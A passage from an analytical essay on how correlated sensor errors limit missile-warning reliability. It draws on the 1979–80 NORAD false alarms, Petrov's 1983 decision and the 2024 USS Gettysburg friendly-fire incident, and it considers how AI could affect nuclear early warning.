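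These figures depend heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose a software fault sets off every sensor at once in one period out of 1,000, and jamming blinds all of them in 5% of attacks. Each sensor still detects 90% of attacks and gives false alarms 1% of the time.

| Rule | Attacks detected, independent errors | Attacks detected, shared causes | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, shared causes |
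|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 81% | 85.3% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Either of two | 99% | 94.7% | 1.99% | 1.89% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 94.2% | 0.03% | 0.12% |

When an alarm requires both sensors, false alarms now come about every two and a half years instead of every 27. Adding sensors can't bring the false alarm rate below 0.1%, because the software fault triggers all of them. Correlated errors similarly limit what a panel of language models can add. Requiring both sensors detects slightly more attacks than before, because the two now tend to miss the same ones. But a planner who chose the either-of-two rule to catch nearly every attack would miss about one in 19 instead of one in 100.

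### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Four American command posts evaluated warnings at the time: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. They handled ambiguous signals in up to three stages and settled nearly all of them at the first, a missile display conference between duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one. Hart and Goldwater count 78 display conferences about possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, on top of thousands of routine ones, but only four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months.

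One of the four began on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon phoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as saying that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Waiting two minutes for a second sensor would have used up much of that time.

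On 9 November, simulated data entered NORAD's live warning computers. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that all four command posts then displayed a massive Soviet attack. Their agreement did not confirm the attack, because all four displays had the same source, as in circular reporting. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board. The radar sites reported no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that satellite data had not confirmed the attack after six minutes either.

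Wright blames a technician who loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this common version. It reports that a simulated attack from test software running on NORAD's computers somehow reached the live display, and that NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. Either way, the remedy was to keep tests away from the live system. NORAD spent $16 million leasing and buying equipment for a separate test site, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

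The alarm of 3 June 1980 was less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m. the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The command's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines anyway. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

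Hart and Goldwater explain why the staff disbelieved the data within minutes. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine missiles also sent their data directly to all four command posts, and those feeds showed nothing. The reported launches followed no logical pattern, and the posts were receiving different numbers. The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that when NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June, bomber crews started their engines again, but the staffs contained the alarm without a threat assessment conference.

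The direct feeds protected the system on 3 June because they bypassed the faulty equipment. The protection was incomplete because data from the radars that tracked intercontinental missiles went only to NORAD, so the other posts had no separate view of it. NORAD, which had been unable to see its outgoing messages, added a display of them and changed the test format. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

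Hart and Goldwater defend starting the engines as prudent. Crews can shut them down again, but an enemy may notice the alert. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive also reports that when journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond with one of their own, a defence official would not rule it out.

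The conferences also caused problems. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But it triggered preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

Hart and Goldwater also noticed "an air of confusion" after the staff rejected the data. They asked whether the same staff, while searching for a fault, could have recognised a real attack that began with stray signals. Failing to recognise it would be a case of decision paralysis, but the false alarms can't show how likely that is.

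The political scientist Scott Sagan has a different objection to the official confidence in human judgment. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the results might have been worse if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests, or if relations had been tenser. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one of them at first seemed to be heading for the United States. If this had happened on 3 June, the sensors could have detected real missiles while the displays showed imaginary ones.

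### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. His screens indicated one American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor when the sun, the base and the satellite were almost exactly in line.

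Petrov was in a harder position than the American crews. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which might give about 15 minutes of warning. The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its warning system that year to extend this to perhaps 30. But no radar could confirm a satellite warning during the added 15 minutes, so a leader who wanted to use that time would have had to trust the satellites alone.

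He decided that the alarm was false, reasoning that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars later showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He was right, but his reasoning would have failed against an enemy that began with a few missiles aimed at command posts. The American crews relied on a similar expectation when they dismissed illogical launch warnings in 1980, though they also had direct sensor data.

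The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. This dealt with the error, because clouds that reflect the sun towards one satellite won't reflect it towards the other. Both satellites detected heat, so the arrangement was not dual phenomenology. But sensors can be independent in the way that matters if no single cause can produce false readings in both, and two sensors of the same type may be enough if planners know which cause to guard against.

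Russia may have few satellites left for such checks. Podvig reported in December 2025 that only one seemed to be working, but later wrote that the satellites "may not be dead yet". *Early warning*, a guide to the Russian system, lists four that may have been operational in January 2026 and says reliable detection would probably take ten. Without satellites, Russian leaders would again depend on a single kind of sensor and have about half the warning time.

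### The USS Gettysburg

Warships face the same problem with even less time. Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another. The strike group had been fighting off drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi forces and had mistaken a friendly jet for an anti-ship cruise missile.

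The Navy published its investigation a year later. Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, and Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025) describe several systems that should have helped to identify the jets:

| System | Purpose | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | Shares positions between ships and aircraft | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening |
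| Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) | Gets coded replies from friendly aircraft | Old or missing returns, which did not match the tracks on the ships' shared radar network |
| The cruiser's own radar | Tracks aircraft and missiles | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed shortly before the shooting |
| E-2D radar aircraft | Watches from above | Radar trouble during the same period |

Link 16 was working again more than two hours before the shooting, so its outage can't fully explain it. The cruiser's crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

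Crew members didn't clearly understand which identification functions were working, and a missing reply is weaker evidence of a missile when the system may be down. Suppose a working IFF system gets replies from 98% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the system is down a third of the time, about 35% of friendly aircraft will seem silent, and the ratio falls to about three. A crew that wrongly believes the system is working would treat weak evidence as nearly conclusive. A voting rule should count a broken sensor as an abstention.

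The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They found that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to the crew (Breaking Defense, 2025). The U.S. Navy summary also cites a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. The captain told investigators he was surprised to learn that strike jets had been reassigned to air defence.

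At 11:25 p.m. a legal officer in the strike group noticed friendly markings on the supposed cruise missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Seck quotes the finding that the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Defense-Aerospace reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard, so others may have tried to stop the shooting.

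The choice was hasty and the correction was slow. Both launches were between 11:25 and 11:26, so an order three minutes later would have been too late to prevent the attack on either jet. It still mattered because the ship had also targeted a third jet, though it never fired at that one. A standing rule that anyone who hears a report of friendly fire must immediately order a pause might have helped more than further discussion. Such a rule adds risk when real missiles are arriving, but a short pause in firing at one disputed track need not stop a ship from defending itself against others.

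This was a failure of sensors and command, not of AI. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in the Aegis combat system and has changed its training.

### What AI would change in nuclear warning

Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran Project Maven, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But Shanahan considered indirect use all but certain, through intelligence tools and conventional sensors that shape what leaders believe. Hayes assumes that American warning systems already use various AI applications but names none.

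One argument for using AI is the number of launches to track. Hayes contrasts the 6 to 20 missiles that an American satellite warning base might track on a quiet shift with the hundreds that armies may fire in a day of war. AI could also make detection more consistent. If it raised each sensor's detection rate from 90% to 95% and halved its false alarms to 0.5%, requiring both sensors to agree would detect 90% of attacks instead of 81%, and false alarms would fall to a quarter of their former rate. Software that recognised a launch sooner could give officers more time to wait for the radar. Shanahan accepts that better early warning could be stabilising, but thinks the danger of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweighs the benefits. Which is greater depends partly on whether governments use the extra minutes to check warnings or to act sooner.

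The gain in accuracy could disappear if one model processes the data from both sensors. A satellite and a radar detect different things, but if the same software identifies missiles in both sets of data, one fault can produce two matching alarms. A shared fault in one period out of 1,000 would cause 40 times as many false alarms as the improved sensors would produce independently. NORAD's message equipment had a fault of this kind in 1980, and the staff discovered it because they could still see the direct feeds.

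Cueing, in which one sensor's output is used to point another, could make the sensors less independent in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a satellite alarm makes the radar's software accept fainter echoes at that spot, raising its false alarm rate there from 1% to 10%. Both sensors would then give a false alarm together ten times as often, even though their hardware is separate and each model passes its own tests. Cueing also helps a radar find real missiles, so a warning centre would have to measure both effects.

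AI could also make a false alarm more believable. The random twos of June 1980 looked wrong to experienced staff. A language model asked to summarise them might have dropped the inconsistencies and described a coherent attack, much as the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship looked like ordinary intelligence. Shanahan worries about automation bias under stress and about leaders who don't know that AI has shaped their information. He proposes requiring disclosure when generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options, and he judged the language models of 2025 too brittle for that work. Models have improved since, but a more capable one can still receive corrupted data, and staff may question its output less.

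Better training data would help with known errors, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds. It would have helped less in 1983, when the satellites were new to the warning system and its operators had little experience with them or with such reflections. A warning centre could let AI search for inconsistencies while keeping each sensor's direct feed on a separate display. Under a two-sensor rule, a model that interprets satellite data should count as part of the satellite system, and its agreement with the satellite should never replace a radar track.
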